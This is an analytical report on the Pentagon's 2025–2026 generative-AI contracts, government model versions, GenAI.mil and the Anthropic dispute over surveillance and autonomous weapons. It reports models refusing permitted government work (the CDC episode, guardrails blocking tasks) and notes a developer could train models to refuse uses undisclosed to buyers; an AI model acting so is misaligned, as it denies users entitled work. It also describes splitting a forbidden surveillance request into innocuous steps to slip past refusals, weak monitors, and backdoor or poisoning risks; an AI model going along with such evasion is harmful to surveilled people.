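The records contain little about how that competition worked. They list the "number of bidders" as "not applicable", so an outsider can't tell whether any companies lost, or which ones. All four agreements, even Google's, qualified as prototype deals because a nontraditional contractor took part.

Glenn Parham, a former technical lead for generative AI at CDAO, told NBC News that work on the program began in October 2024, after President Joe Biden issued an order on AI and national security. The program originally focused on more established companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Parham said that when he took a government buyout in March 2025, "there had not been a single discussion with anyone from X or xAI". He said xAI's selection "kind of came out of nowhere".

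xAI's founder, Elon Musk, spent part of that spring as a White House adviser running the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the administration's cost-cutting effort. It's natural to suspect a favor. But Parham left four months before the award and couldn't say what happened afterward, and by July Musk and President Trump had fallen out so badly that Trump was threatening Musk's government contracts. There was also an ordinary reason to add another supplier. Morgan Plummer of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, said the Pentagon benefits from working with as many organizations as possible. CDAO could have settled the matter by explaining its choice, but it did not answer NBC's written questions about it.

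Days before the Pentagon announced the awards, xAI's chatbot Grok had praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler" in posts on Musk's social network X. xAI had to apologize, according to AFP's *Pentagon inks contracts for Musk's xAI, competitors* (2025). Senate Minority Leader Chuck Schumer called the contract "wrong" and "dangerous". The Pentagon replied that the episode did not justify excluding xAI. It said that several frontier models had "produced questionable outputs" during development, and that it would manage such risks during the prototype work.

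That reply is less convincing because Grok's outburst was not a typical model error. Khlaaf told DefenseScoop that it followed xAI's own change to Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a user's question. By this account, the company had tried to nudge the model toward a certain viewpoint, and Khlaaf concluded that a supplier able to do that has too much control over military systems. But xAI could make such a change only where it had access to the running model, as it did on X.

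xAI was also behind on paperwork. Parham said that government security approval had taken Anthropic and OpenAI more than a year, and that xAI had not gone through the process by March. The Pentagon answered that the approval a company needed would depend on the use, and that every company would have to get its models authorized for the networks involved. The first several weeks would go to meetings with officials and choosing problems to work on. So Grok was unlikely to reach military users soon, whatever the merits of choosing it.

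In September Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth whether Musk had received "inappropriate or undue consideration". She also asked whether officials had discussed the contract with Musk while he was in government, whether DOGE had reviewed it, and who would be responsible for failures that Grok caused, according to her office's *Warren Questions Pentagon Awarding $200 Million Contract to Integrate Elon Musk's “Grok* (2025). She saw no sign that the contract restricted how Musk could use data about national security or competitors, and feared that the Pentagon might find it hard to switch suppliers later.

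*The MechaHitler defense contract is raising red flags* reported that Warren also asked how xAI's contract differed from the others. The papers that The Intercept obtained a year later partly answer her question. The four contracts shared much of their language, and the Pentagon initially committed the same sum to each company. The papers don't explain why officials picked xAI.

From the other political direction, Reason's *Pentagon Awards up to $200 Million to AI Companies* objected that the chosen models were full of ideological bias and singled out xAI and Anthropic as especially worrying.

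### "Commercial-first" and the complaint about testing

CDAO defended the program as part of a "commercial-first approach". Doug Matty, who led the office, said that building on products already for sale would speed up the use of advanced AI in warfighting, intelligence and business systems. The economics favor this argument, because the Pentagon could hardly expect to build a comparable model with what it planned to spend. OpenAI alone said in March 2025 that it would raise up to $40 billion from investors, fifty times the combined ceilings of the four agreements.

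Before the awards, a Pentagon group called Task Force Lima had studied generative AI for almost 18 months, and in December 2024 it endorsed the technology's use with technical guardrails and procedural precautions. Parts of the military remained wary. In guidance from the fall of 2024, the Marine Corps told staff to "distrust and verify all outputs prior to use".

Khlaaf objected mainly to the speed of the awards. She told DefenseScoop that proper testing and risk assessment usually take far longer than the Pentagon had spent on them, and the department had recently cut its operational testing office by half. Based on the published evidence, she thought the four companies' models would probably fall short of the usual standard for critical military systems. Independent checks had long been a basic requirement for such systems, and a company's own test results could not replace them.

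CDAO answered that testing would be part of the work. An official wrote that the department would "assess both the opportunities and risks" of the models during prototyping, but declined to elaborate. This is reasonable for an experiment, since it's difficult to test a model for a military job before anyone has defined the job.

Khlaaf replied that experiments carry risks too. If a company trains a model further on sensitive military data, an outsider may be able to extract some of that data from the model's answers. Anthropic had announced this kind of training. Someone could also plant corrupted material in the public text that models learn from, or give a model a hidden behavior that appears only under certain conditions. Khlaaf didn't think office work was safe either, because small errors in routine documents can carry over into intelligence reports and military decisions.

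Retired general Jack Shanahan was more sympathetic to the program but annoyed by CDAO's reticence. He argued that officials could have said, without revealing anything sensitive, that they would work with the companies on testing. He was happy for staff to "play around" with the models but wanted much stronger evidence, from both the companies' internal tests and the government's own, before anyone used them in operations.

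Shanahan also wanted to know whether the companies had handed over their model weights, the numbers that encode what a model has learned. The government could examine a model far more closely with its weights than by asking it questions. Anthropic told DefenseScoop that it does not share its weights. It pointed instead to its safety testing, its certification under an international standard for managing AI, and public rankings of how well Claude resists manipulation. The other three companies did not respond.

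Anthropic's technology, at least, soon moved from experimentation to operational use. By March 2026 the Pentagon was using it under the pilot program to analyze imagery and other intelligence data, according to *A Guide to the Pentagon's Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). Congress still knew little about the terms of such work. In July 2026 Warren (2026) complained to Hegseth that the Pentagon had disclosed almost nothing about its newer agreements for classified networks, except that they allowed all "lawful operational use".

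## Government versions of the models and how they were deployed

A "government version" can be a model that its developer has trained differently, or the ordinary model run on more secure servers under different terms. By the end of 2025, all four companies offered products under such a label. Anthropic described changes to the model itself, while OpenAI, Google and xAI mostly described hosting and product features.

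| Product | What the developer said was different | Main route to Pentagon staff |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Gov | Training: fewer refusals on classified material, better grasp of defense documents, languages and cybersecurity data | Partner platforms on classified networks, from March 2025 |
| ChatGPT Gov, later ChatGPT Mil | Secure hosting; custom national security models for a few customers | GenAI.mil (unclassified), from 31 August 2026 |
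| Gemini for Government | Secure hosting, search across an organization's files, tools for building agents | GenAI.mil (unclassified), from 9 December 2025 |
| Grok for Government | Custom models promised in July 2025; later, workspaces and reasoning modes | GenAI.mil (unclassified), from 31 August 2026 |

### Claude Gov

Anthropic announced Claude Gov on 6 June 2025, when national security agencies were already using it. The company built the models using feedback from those agencies and limited access to people who work in classified environments, according to its *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (2025). In the same announcement, Anthropic said the models "refuse less when engaging with classified information". The ordinary Claude may decline to work with such material at all, as Anthropic later explained to a federal appeals court in its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026).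 Refusing is sensible in a public chatbot, since a member of the public who pastes in a secret document probably shouldn't have it, but it makes the product useless to an intelligence analyst who needs to work with classified material.

Anthropic also promised that Claude Gov would better understand intelligence and defense documents, languages and dialects that matter to national security, and cybersecurity data. It published no test scores with these claims, so outsiders can't tell how large the improvements were. According to the company's brief, Pentagon officials called Claude "far and away the best [AI] model", but they were comparing it with its competitors, so their praise is little evidence of how far Claude Gov differs from the Claude that anyone can buy.

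Claude Gov has a weaker monitor and a looser usage policy than the commercial product. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California listed these differences among its undisputed facts in August 2026. Anthropic said both versions went through the same safety testing before release.

In February 2026 Anthropic said the Pentagon and other security agencies were using Claude for work including intelligence analysis, modeling and simulation, operational planning and cyber operations. The government had also cleared Claude in June 2025, through the federal cloud approval program FedRAMP, for unclassified military systems up to Impact Level 5. Claude could therefore have run on GenAI.mil too, but talks about putting it there turned into the dispute over lawful uses.

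### The OpenAI, Google and xAI versions

"OpenAI for Government", launched in June 2025, was partly a new name for OpenAI's work with existing customers, including the Air Force Research Laboratory, NASA, the National Institutes of Health, the Treasury and the national laboratories. Government buyers would get the company's most capable models in "secure and compliant environments", through ChatGPT Enterprise or ChatGPT Gov. OpenAI offered custom models for national security only "on a limited basis" and didn't explain how it would customize them. Most government users were therefore getting OpenAI's ordinary models with different hosting.

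According to Lopez in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*, the Pentagon's later edition, ChatGPT Mil, is for "document-heavy unclassified work" such as planning, policy and logistics. It offers chat, file uploads, projects and custom assistants, as the commercial ChatGPT does.

Google sold Gemini for Government as a package of cloud hosting, models and agent tools. Google Cloud (2025) emphasized that its commercial cloud already had approval for FedRAMP's "High" tier and Impact Level 5, and that the service was for unclassified business processes. According to a news aggregator's summary, Particle News' *Pentagon Launches GenAI.mil, Opening Google’s Gemini to 3 Million Users*, Google and the Pentagon said that military data would not train Google's public models. This promise protects the Pentagon but does not limit what it may ask Gemini to do. The summary also describes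 a link to Google Search, which lets the model base its answers on current web pages.

Grok for Government is the hardest to assess. Grok became available on GenAI.mil 13 months after xAI promised custom models for national security. The Pentagon listed the supplier as Starshield AI and advertised "deep-thinking inference", a choice of fast or expert reasoning, persistent projects and reusable "playbooks". These details don't show whether this version refuses different requests from the public one, or whether anyone trained it on military material.

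ChatGPT and Grok both joined the platform on 31 August 2026 (Fortune, 2026). xAI had started well behind OpenAI on security approvals, but OpenAI waited just as long, so approvals alone probably don't explain the delay.

### A forbidden request, step by step

Suppose an analyst on a classified network uses a contractor's software to ask Claude Gov for a ranked list of Americans who attended protests, compiled from phone locations, purchases and social media posts. Anthropic's terms forbid this as mass surveillance of Americans.

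Claude might refuse the request, and refusal is the only Anthropic safeguard that can stop it immediately. But refusal depends on the analyst being candid. If the analyst asks Claude to match two tables by phone number, then remove duplicates, then sort the result, Claude has little reason to object to any step.

If Claude complies, the monitor records a risk score, which has an effect only if someone on the government's side looks at it and decides to act.

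The analyst's supervisors and the unit's lawyers are in a much better position because they can ask what the list is for, read the work and order the analyst to stop. The contractor accepted Anthropic's usage policy and supplies the software, so it may be able to suspend the account, though it would be acting against its own customer.

Anthropic would not know about any of this unless the contractor, a whistleblower or a journalist told it about the list. Even then it could not turn the model off. Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reports, from the company's filing with the appeals court, that it has no "kill switch". Anthropic could end the agreement and withhold its next model, but the copy already on the network would keep working until the contractor or the Pentagon removed it.

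In early 2026, an Anthropic executive asked a software vendor about the use of Claude in a military operation. The Pentagon, which was the vendor's customer, took offense. Anthropic had no technical means of acting on the vendor's answer. The California court found no evidence that Anthropic did anything to stop the use of Claude in the operation, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to it.

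The same analyst using the commercial Claude would also face Anthropic's live safeguards. Gemini for Government falls somewhere in between. Google runs it on its own cloud and so controls the machines, but that does not necessarily mean its contract lets it read prompts or suspend a military user.

The account of Claude Gov comes largely from a sworn declaration by Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, and the company had a strong incentive in court to stress how little control it had. But the government, which had its own technical staff and a strong motive to contradict Ramasamy, did not rebut him on this point. Emil Michael swore on 17 March 2026 that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. In his next declaration, a week later, he dropped that claim and discussed only the risk in new versions of the model.

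### Control over the next version

The remaining risk is harder to dismiss because Anthropic agrees that it can influence Claude's behavior before delivery. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) discusses at length how it does so. The company has disabled some tasks outright, such as helping to make biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons. It also trains Claude on a "constitution", a written set of principles such as avoiding harm and respecting privacy and political freedom.

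A ban on weapon recipes is easier to check for than broad principles, because a buyer can't list in advance every order that a model might treat as inconsistent with political freedom. The court was describing Claude in general. Claude Gov has different guardrails, so some of these limits may be weaker there.

At a hearing in July 2026, Justice Department lawyer James Harlow based the government's case on this difficulty. He argued that the Pentagon can take a rifle apart to see whether it matches the specification, but that a frontier model is too large and opaque for that. He said the Pentagon also wants the newest models, and each new one gives the developer another chance to add a guardrail without disclosing it. Judge Rita Lin asked whether drones were so different, since each shipment could contain altered software. Harlow replied that AI was harder to inspect than ordinary software.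 Parloff (2026) covered the exchange live in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*.

The Pentagon protects itself by testing each new Claude model. Evaluators give the model prompts that imitate real work, then compare its answers with those of baseline models and people. Anthropic doesn't run or supervise these tests and only responds to feedback and requests. The tests should catch a model that refuses to help with routine military planning, but they could easily miss a refusal that appears only in situations nobody thought to try, which are common in war.

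The Pentagon can also keep using the version it has. A deployed Claude doesn't change on its own, although Michael had warned of "drift", in which it might degrade as Anthropic fed it new data. Keeping an old version has a serious drawback, though, because developers release better models every few months.

Anthropic's lawyer, Michael Mongan, answered that all of this is true of every frontier developer. That helps Anthropic rebut the charge that it is unusually dangerous. It also means Google, OpenAI and xAI can shape what the military's models will refuse, including in ways their contracts don't mention. A developer could train a model to refuse some uses even after giving up every contractual limit, as long as the Pentagon accepted the model.

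### The refused prompts at the CDC

The best-documented case of a model refusing government work occurred at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), where the commercial Claude refused some prompts in 2025. The public record doesn't reproduce the prompts, but commercial Claude declines to help with biological weapons, and disease researchers ask many questions about dangerous microbes. The refused prompts may have been research questions that resembled requests for help with weapons.

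While Anthropic and its partners were fixing the problem, the company told the Pentagon in an email that the matter was "now almost resolved". The California court found no indication that the CDC considered the limits malicious or negligent, or was unhappy with the fix.

Harlow nonetheless raised the episode as a preview of what the Pentagon feared, since a guardrail had stopped an agency from doing permitted work. When Lin pointed out that the episode involved the commercial model, Harlow answered that it still showed a guardrail at work, and that a similar block in a war could endanger soldiers and civilians. The D.C. Circuit likewise noted that Claude's restrictions had blocked tasks for government users "on more than one occasion".

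Lin's objection is strong. The CDC had a version tuned for the general public, and Anthropic built Claude Gov because public guardrails hinder government specialists. A refusal by the commercial model is therefore poor evidence of how Claude Gov behaves in the field. Still, the CDC may not have had a better version to choose, because Anthropic had announced Claude Gov only for classified environments, and a public health agency does most of its work outside them.

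In August 2025, Anthropic and the General Services Administration announced a broader offer for civilian agencies, with an agreement to supply all three branches of government. The California court calls the product in that deal "Claude Gov", but it may have confused two products. Claude Gov was reserved for classified work, and the Department of Veterans Affairs called its own product "Claude for Government". Purchasing officials also offered Anthropic's models through USAi, another government AI service. Agreements like this made it easy for an agency to start using Claude, but an agency that picked the wrong version could still have the same problem as the CDC.

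### GenAI.mil

The Pentagon opened GenAI.mil on 9 December 2025 with Gemini for Government as its only model. The Department of War described Gemini as the first of several models in *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the platform to staff in a memorandum the same day. According to Arroyo's *Hegseth Memo Instructs Defense Dept. to Use Military AI Platform* (2025), he described it as suitable for controlled unclassified information and for tasks such as research and writing documents. He expected every member of the department to use it and wrote that AI "should be your teammate".

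Michael promised that 3 million people would have AI on their desktops by the end of that week, and admitted that the department had "very little to show" for the previous five years of AI work (DefenseScoop, 2025). Within about two months, the platform had passed a million unique users and five of the six military branches had made it their main AI platform, according to DefenseScoop's *5 out of 6 military branches have elevated GenAI.mil*. Michael put the total at 1.5 million in June 2026, compared with 80,000 AI users in December (DefenseScoop, 2026). By the start of September it was 1.7 million, more than half the workforce.

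These totals seem to count anyone who has ever used the service. The Next Web's *The Pentagon’s AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* describes the June figure as daily users, which can't be right if the Pentagon's other numbers are correct. In late June the Department of War said that over 1.6 million people had produced "tens of millions of prompts" in the first six months. Even 99 million prompts would come to about 62 per person, or two or three a week. Many people had evidently only tried the tool or used it occasionally.

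Staff gained access to agents on 10 March 2026, when Google added Agent Designer, which lets them build an agent by describing it in ordinary language. Kelly (2026), a Google vice president, presented it as a tool for unclassified tasks. The examples in the Department of War's *Launch of Agent Designer* are mostly paperwork: generating after-action reports, turning images into memos, and building an app to analyze financial data.

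Staff built more than 103,000 agents in under five weeks. A Pentagon official told Breaking Defense that people had used them in 1.1 million sessions by mid-April, an average of fewer than 11 per agent, where a session is one person using one agent once. At the rate the official gave, about 180,000 sessions a week, each agent averaged less than two uses a week. Since a popular agent can account for thousands of sessions, many of the others must have sat idle. This isn't surprising, because agents take so little effort to build, but it makes the number of agents a bad measure of their value.

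A Pentagon official named Glassman told a conference in April that the department had lost "some really, really good people" through its resignation program and that the pressure on staffing would continue, DefenseScoop (2026) reported. Glassman presented GenAI.mil as a foundation for coping with those losses and said CDAO had begun releasing its own agents.

There is little evidence that agents have filled the gap. The Pentagon said in June that staff had used the platform to cut "many tasks from months to days", but it didn't name a task or compare the work before and after, so the claim is hard to assess. A report that took two months because it sat in someone's inbox would go faster with any new process, and a quick draft may still need days of correction. OpenAI's 2025 announcement did give a figure, reporting that Pennsylvania state employees in a pilot saved about 105 minutes a day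 on routine tasks with ChatGPT. But those were civilian office workers, and the figure doesn't show how well an agent can carry out a long military task with little supervision.

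## The Pentagon's demand for any lawful use, autumn 2025 to February 2026

Claude already had the security approval it needed for GenAI.mil when the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing the platform in the fall of 2025. The Pentagon then told the company to drop every restriction in its usage policy and let the department, its contractors and their subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, refused to drop its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

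Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Under Secretary Emil Michael began exchanging emails and draft contract language on 4 December 2025. On 15 January Amodei sent a detailed explanation of the limits Anthropic wanted. He wrote that the limits were based on the company's knowledge of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", and that Anthropic was not second-guessing how the Pentagon ran its operations. He also offered more than once to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

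The emails continued until 4 March, after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. That morning Michael wrote that "we are very close here" and apparently attached new wording. The two sides may have been closer to agreeing on contract text than their public statements suggested.

### Which agreement was in dispute

The dispute began over the proposed GenAI.mil deployment, which would have needed a new contract. News coverage can give the impression that it was over Anthropic's $200 million award of July 2025, which was a separate prototype agreement with CDAO. Claude was reaching classified networks separately, inside a prime contractor's software, and the terms for that work already contained both restrictions. When Michael later explained why he considered Anthropic a risk, he complained about its negotiating position, its dealings with the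 press and its questions about a military operation. He did not cite a breach of the award or of the prime contractor's terms.

At first, Anthropic was declining to sign a new contract on terms it disliked. Any company may do that, and it normally loses only the new business. The Pentagon widened the dispute in January, when Hegseth ordered "any lawful use" language for all of the department's AI contracts, so the restrictions in the prime contractor's terms would also have to be removed. By late February he was demanding that Anthropic allow all lawful uses of its products in general, and threatening to end the whole relationship if it refused.

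The demand also affected the July 2025 award. Hegseth's order mentions only "any DoW contract", so a lawyer could have argued about whether it covered an other transaction agreement like this one. This hardly mattered in practice, because the Pentagon wanted the same term everywhere.

### Hegseth's memorandum of 9 January

The order was part of an AI strategy, one of three memoranda on AI, data and innovation that the Department of War (2026) issued on 9 January. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) describes them as a "wartime-speed" program. Under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", Hegseth wrote that the Pentagon must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He gave the under secretary for acquisition 180 days, until 8 July, to add the standard language.

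A contract with this term still limits the Pentagon to lawful uses. But the Pentagon's own lawyers decide first what the law allows, and a developer that disagrees has no separate promise to rely on. The permitted uses can also expand without a new negotiation if Congress repeals a restriction or the Pentagon rewrites one of its own policies.

Hegseth's approach to risk was also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's. He wrote that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means how reliably a model does what people intend. He wanted the military to have the newest models within 30 days of their public release and GenAI.mil to be available at every classification level.

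One of Hegseth's seven flagship projects, Agent Network, would develop AI agents for managing battles, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". A kill chain is the steps from finding a target to striking it. Another project, Swarm Forge, would test new ways of fighting with AI. Anthropic's restriction on autonomous warfare was clearly relevant to work the Pentagon was planning, although Hegseth did not order weapons that choose their own targets.

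The argument had become public by then. News reports quoted Hegseth as saying that the Pentagon would not "employ AI models that won't allow you to fight wars". This was an unfair description of Claude, since Anthropic's terms already allowed intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. Amodei published a long essay in January calling for "bright red lines" against abuses of AI within democracies, and discussed the subject with The New York Times on 12 February. He and Michael both complained about the "noise" in their emails.

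### What the surveillance restriction would have barred

The government can lawfully learn a great deal about Americans without a warrant. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to get a person's past location records from a phone company. But data brokers sell location records gathered by phone apps, and the Court did not decide whether an agency needs a warrant to buy them. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) pointed out that the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations. He noted that the intelligence agencies have acknowledged privacy concerns about the practice, and that members of both parties in Congress oppose it.

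Suppose a Pentagon office buys three commercial files covering a city of a million adults. The first shows where phones have been, with an advertising code in place of each owner's name. The second lists the websites visited under each code. The third is a marketing database of names, home addresses and employers.

Each file reveals little about a named person's life by itself, but the office can combine them. If a phone is usually at one address at night and at one workplace on weekdays, it probably belongs to the person the marketing database lists at both. Once the office has matched the code to a name, it can add the person's web browsing and see which clinic or church the person visits, and whose phones were in the same room on a given evening.

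A human analyst could do all of this, but at two hours per profile, a million profiles would take 1,000 analysts a full year. Hardly any agency would spend that much labor on people it has no reason to suspect. AI agents could do the matching far faster and more cheaply. Labor costs once protected most people from this kind of scrutiny, and no law replaces that protection as those costs fall. Amodei had this in mind when he argued that such surveillance is legal only because the law "has not yet caught up" with AI.

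Under an any-lawful-use contract, the Pentagon could ask Claude to build those million profiles if its lawyers concluded that buying and combining the files was legal. The lawyers would also have to consider the Pentagon's own rules on how intelligence units collect and keep information about Americans. Anthropic's restriction would have barred the project even if the lawyers found it legal.

It would not have barred lawful foreign intelligence or counterintelligence, both of which Amodei said he supported. It would presumably have allowed an investigation of one suspected spy too. Cases between one suspect and a whole city are harder. If the Pentagon wanted profiles of the 5,000 people living closest to a missile base because it suspected that a foreign agent was among them, that would be counterintelligence, but nearly all of the 5,000 would be innocent Americans. Amodei's statement gives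 no number at which surveillance becomes "mass", so a Pentagon lawyer would have had good reason to want a tighter definition.

President Trump later directed in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) that national security agencies must not use AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities". This limit does not settle the matter, because a lawful purchase of commercial data, authorized by the right official, clearly complies with it.

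Amodei also gave Michael a technical reason for the restriction: Claude might end up "collecting more information about U.S. persons than the user intended". An agent told to find everything about a foreign suspect could also collect records on the suspect's American cousins. But the same thing could happen in the foreign intelligence work that Anthropic allowed, so this is a better argument for careful controls than for a ban. The argument about outdated law is stronger, and it doesn't depend on Claude making mistakes. If a government shouldn't have a detailed file on every citizen, a more accurate model makes the problem worse.

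### What the weapons restriction would have barred

The Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, a department policy. Deputy Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter issued it in November 2012, and the department last updated it in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026).

The current text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A weapon meets this definition even if an operator is watching and can stop it. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected, although it may find possible targets, rank them and determine when to fire.

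The directive doesn't require a person to approve each strike, though many people believe it does. Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked on defenses against drones, said publicly in 2021 that it did, and CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* called this "simply wrong". The 2023 version did not add such a requirement. It requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't define "appropriate". A commander could arguably meet the standard by choosing the area, time and type of target before launch, then leaving the weapon to pick out individual targets.

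The directive requires three senior officials to approve a new autonomous weapon before formal development, and three to approve it again before troops can use it. Michael's post makes him one of the officials in the first review, so Anthropic was negotiating its weapons restriction with someone who would help decide which autonomous weapons the Pentagon develops.

Before development starts, the reviewers must verify that the design keeps the weapon within the time and area its commander intends. A weapon that can't stay within those limits must break off the attack or get instructions from an operator. The design must also account for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and the developers need a preliminary legal review and a plan for realistic testing. Before fielding, the reviewers check that the tests covered possible enemy countermeasures, that operators can understand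 the controls and switch functions off, and that someone will watch for changes that could make the weapon fail.

A supervised system does not need the senior reviews if it defends a base, ship or vehicle against sudden or massed attacks and fires at objects such as missiles, not at people. The Deputy Secretary can also waive the reviews "in cases of urgent military need", but the requirements for human judgment and testing would still apply. The directive does not cover cyber weapons.

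Applied to Claude, the directive and Anthropic's restriction give different answers mainly when no person chooses the targets:

| Possible use of Claude | Under Directive 3000.09 | Under Anthropic's restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking targets for an officer, who decides which to strike | Semi-autonomous; no senior review | Allowed |
| Helping a ship shoot down incoming missiles while an operator supervises | Autonomous, but exempt from senior review | Probably allowed, since a person can intervene and the targets are objects |
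| Directing drones that find and kill enemy soldiers without further human approval | Allowed after both senior reviews, or with a waiver | Barred |
| Running a cyberattack on a foreign military network | Outside the directive | Probably allowed, since the terms permitted offensive cyber operations |

The ship example is uncertain because the two sides used different definitions. Amodei described fully autonomous weapons as those that take people "out of the loop entirely", while the Pentagon's category of autonomous weapons includes supervised ones. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* warns that people routinely confuse these categories, which could lead to dangerous oversights. Anthropic and the Pentagon could have agreed on the principle and still disagreed about missile defense.

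Amodei objected to such weapons mostly on grounds of reliability. He wrote that current frontier models were "simply not reliable enough" to power fully autonomous weapons, and that Anthropic would not knowingly supply a product that endangered American troops and civilians. He also doubted that, without proper oversight, a machine would exercise the judgment of a trained soldier. But he accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day prove critical to national defense. He said that Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on making them more reliable, and that the Pentagon had not accepted. Improvements in the models could therefore remove the main reason for this restriction, though they would strengthen the case for the restriction on surveillance.

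The Pentagon had a decent answer, since its directive already requires it to test each weapon for reliability. If Claude is too error-prone to choose targets, the reviewers should reject the weapon, so a blanket ban by the supplier matters only when the reviewers think the weapon is safe and Anthropic disagrees. Anthropic knows more about how Claude fails, but the Pentagon knows more about the weapon, the enemy and the alternatives.

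The Pentagon can change or waive its own directive, which weakens this answer. In the January memorandum Hegseth created a "Barrier Removal Board" with power to waive non-statutory requirements, and he told CDAO to bring existing AI policy into line with his strategy. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* took the "any lawful use" order to imply that the Pentagon would reassess its earlier restraints.

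On 5 June President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* put the deadline in early September, but the Pentagon had apparently published no new version by early December. The Pentagon must now also review the directive every year, the policy's first fixed schedule for revision, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. If Anthropic had relied on the directive in February, it would have relied on a text that the president ordered updated little more than three months later.

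The directive also requires the Pentagon to test changes made to a weapon's software after the initial trials, and to repeat the senior reviews if the algorithms change substantially. A weapon built around Claude would therefore need new testing whenever the Pentagon swapped in a new model. Testers probably couldn't do that properly within the 30 days Hegseth wanted, at least for a weapon that kills people.

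Claude is also more likely to work in the software that connects sensors, commanders and weapons than inside a drone. CSIS argues that the Pentagon would need to update its definitions to treat this whole kill chain as a weapon system. Until it does, an AI agent could do much of the target selection while officials argue about whether the directive covers it. Anthropic's ban on lethal autonomous *warfare* suits this problem better because it refers to the activity, not a particular piece of equipment.

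### The charge that Anthropic wanted a veto

The Pentagon mostly argued about who should decide how the military could use the models. Michael objected to terms that would "constrain the DoW beyond what is in the law". Hegseth wrote on 27 February that the president and the American people, "not unelected tech executives", would determine the future of the armed forces.

This argument is serious because voters can remove a president and Congress can cut off money for a program, but neither can remove Anthropic's chief executive. A military would also struggle to plan a campaign if each of its dozens of software suppliers had its own list of forbidden uses, which might change when a contract was renewed.

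Amodei agreed that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and wrote that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. In court, Anthropic said it had never challenged the Pentagon's right to choose its contractors and negotiate its terms. On this view, the company was only declining to sell Claude for two purposes, and the Pentagon could buy another model for them.

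Anthropic's power to block a military use depends on whether the Pentagon can buy a suitable alternative. If Claude were the only model good enough for a task, Anthropic's refusal could stop the task. Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had "many other vendors to choose from" that had never raised such concerns. If he was right, the refusal could not stop either use for long, and the Pentagon was objecting to the inconvenience of replacing Claude. That inconvenience was real, since staff had already built Claude into classified work and the switch would take months.

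Michael's most specific evidence that Anthropic sought a veto was his account of a negotiating meeting on 4 December. In a sworn declaration of 24 March, he said Anthropic's leaders told the meeting that the Pentagon "would have to call Anthropic in real time" to seek an exception to one of the restrictions. Michael had called this a demand for "an approval role in the operational decision chain" in his memorandum of 2 March, which Hegseth used to justify the designation. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any restriction on operational decisions beyond the usage policy.

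If Michael's account is accurate, Anthropic was offering to loosen its terms, which would otherwise have prohibited the use even if the Pentagon called for permission. But his account also shows why the Pentagon disliked having to call. An officer with minutes to respond to an attack can't wait for a software company to answer the phone. A rule that only the supplier can waive gives the supplier a veto over that use, at least formally.

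In practice, the officer could have gone ahead without calling. Anthropic could not switch Claude off, so unless Claude refused the request, the Pentagon would have faced a contract dispute afterward. The sensible solution was to agree in advance on how to handle likely emergencies, for instance by listing supervised missile defense in the contract as a permitted use, while keeping the ban on weapons that hunt people.

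The other contested episode was the Anthropic executive's question to a software vendor about Claude's role in a military operation. The court did not name the operation in its account of the facts, but news reports linked the question to the January 2026 raid in which American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro.

Michael treated the question as a sign of hostility, but he also wrote that the use was "clearly permitted" under the prime contractor's existing terms. If so, neither restriction applied, and Anthropic had no contractual basis for stopping the use. The court could not tell from the record whether the executive was worried about Claude's ability to do the work, the morality or legality of the operation, or something else.

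Anthropic had an ordinary reason to ask, since the vendor was one of its few sources of information about whether users were following its terms. A supplier whose limits exist only in a contract has to be able to ask such questions, because if the customer treats them as disloyalty, the supplier can only hope that the customer is complying.

Even with an "any lawful use" clause, the Pentagon could still have worried that Anthropic executives who disliked an operation would train the next Claude to refuse similar work.

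### The ultimatum and the refusal

On 24 February Amodei and Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, met Hegseth and other Pentagon officials. According to Heck, whose account the government does not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". He said nothing about its models being unsafe, insecure or open to tampering.

Hegseth then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, the Pentagon would immediately designate it a supply-chain risk and bar it from working with the department, anyone affiliated with the department, or any other federal agency. Alternatively, Hegseth might invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president require companies to put national defense orders ahead of other business. He would use it to declare Anthropic essential to national security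 and compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

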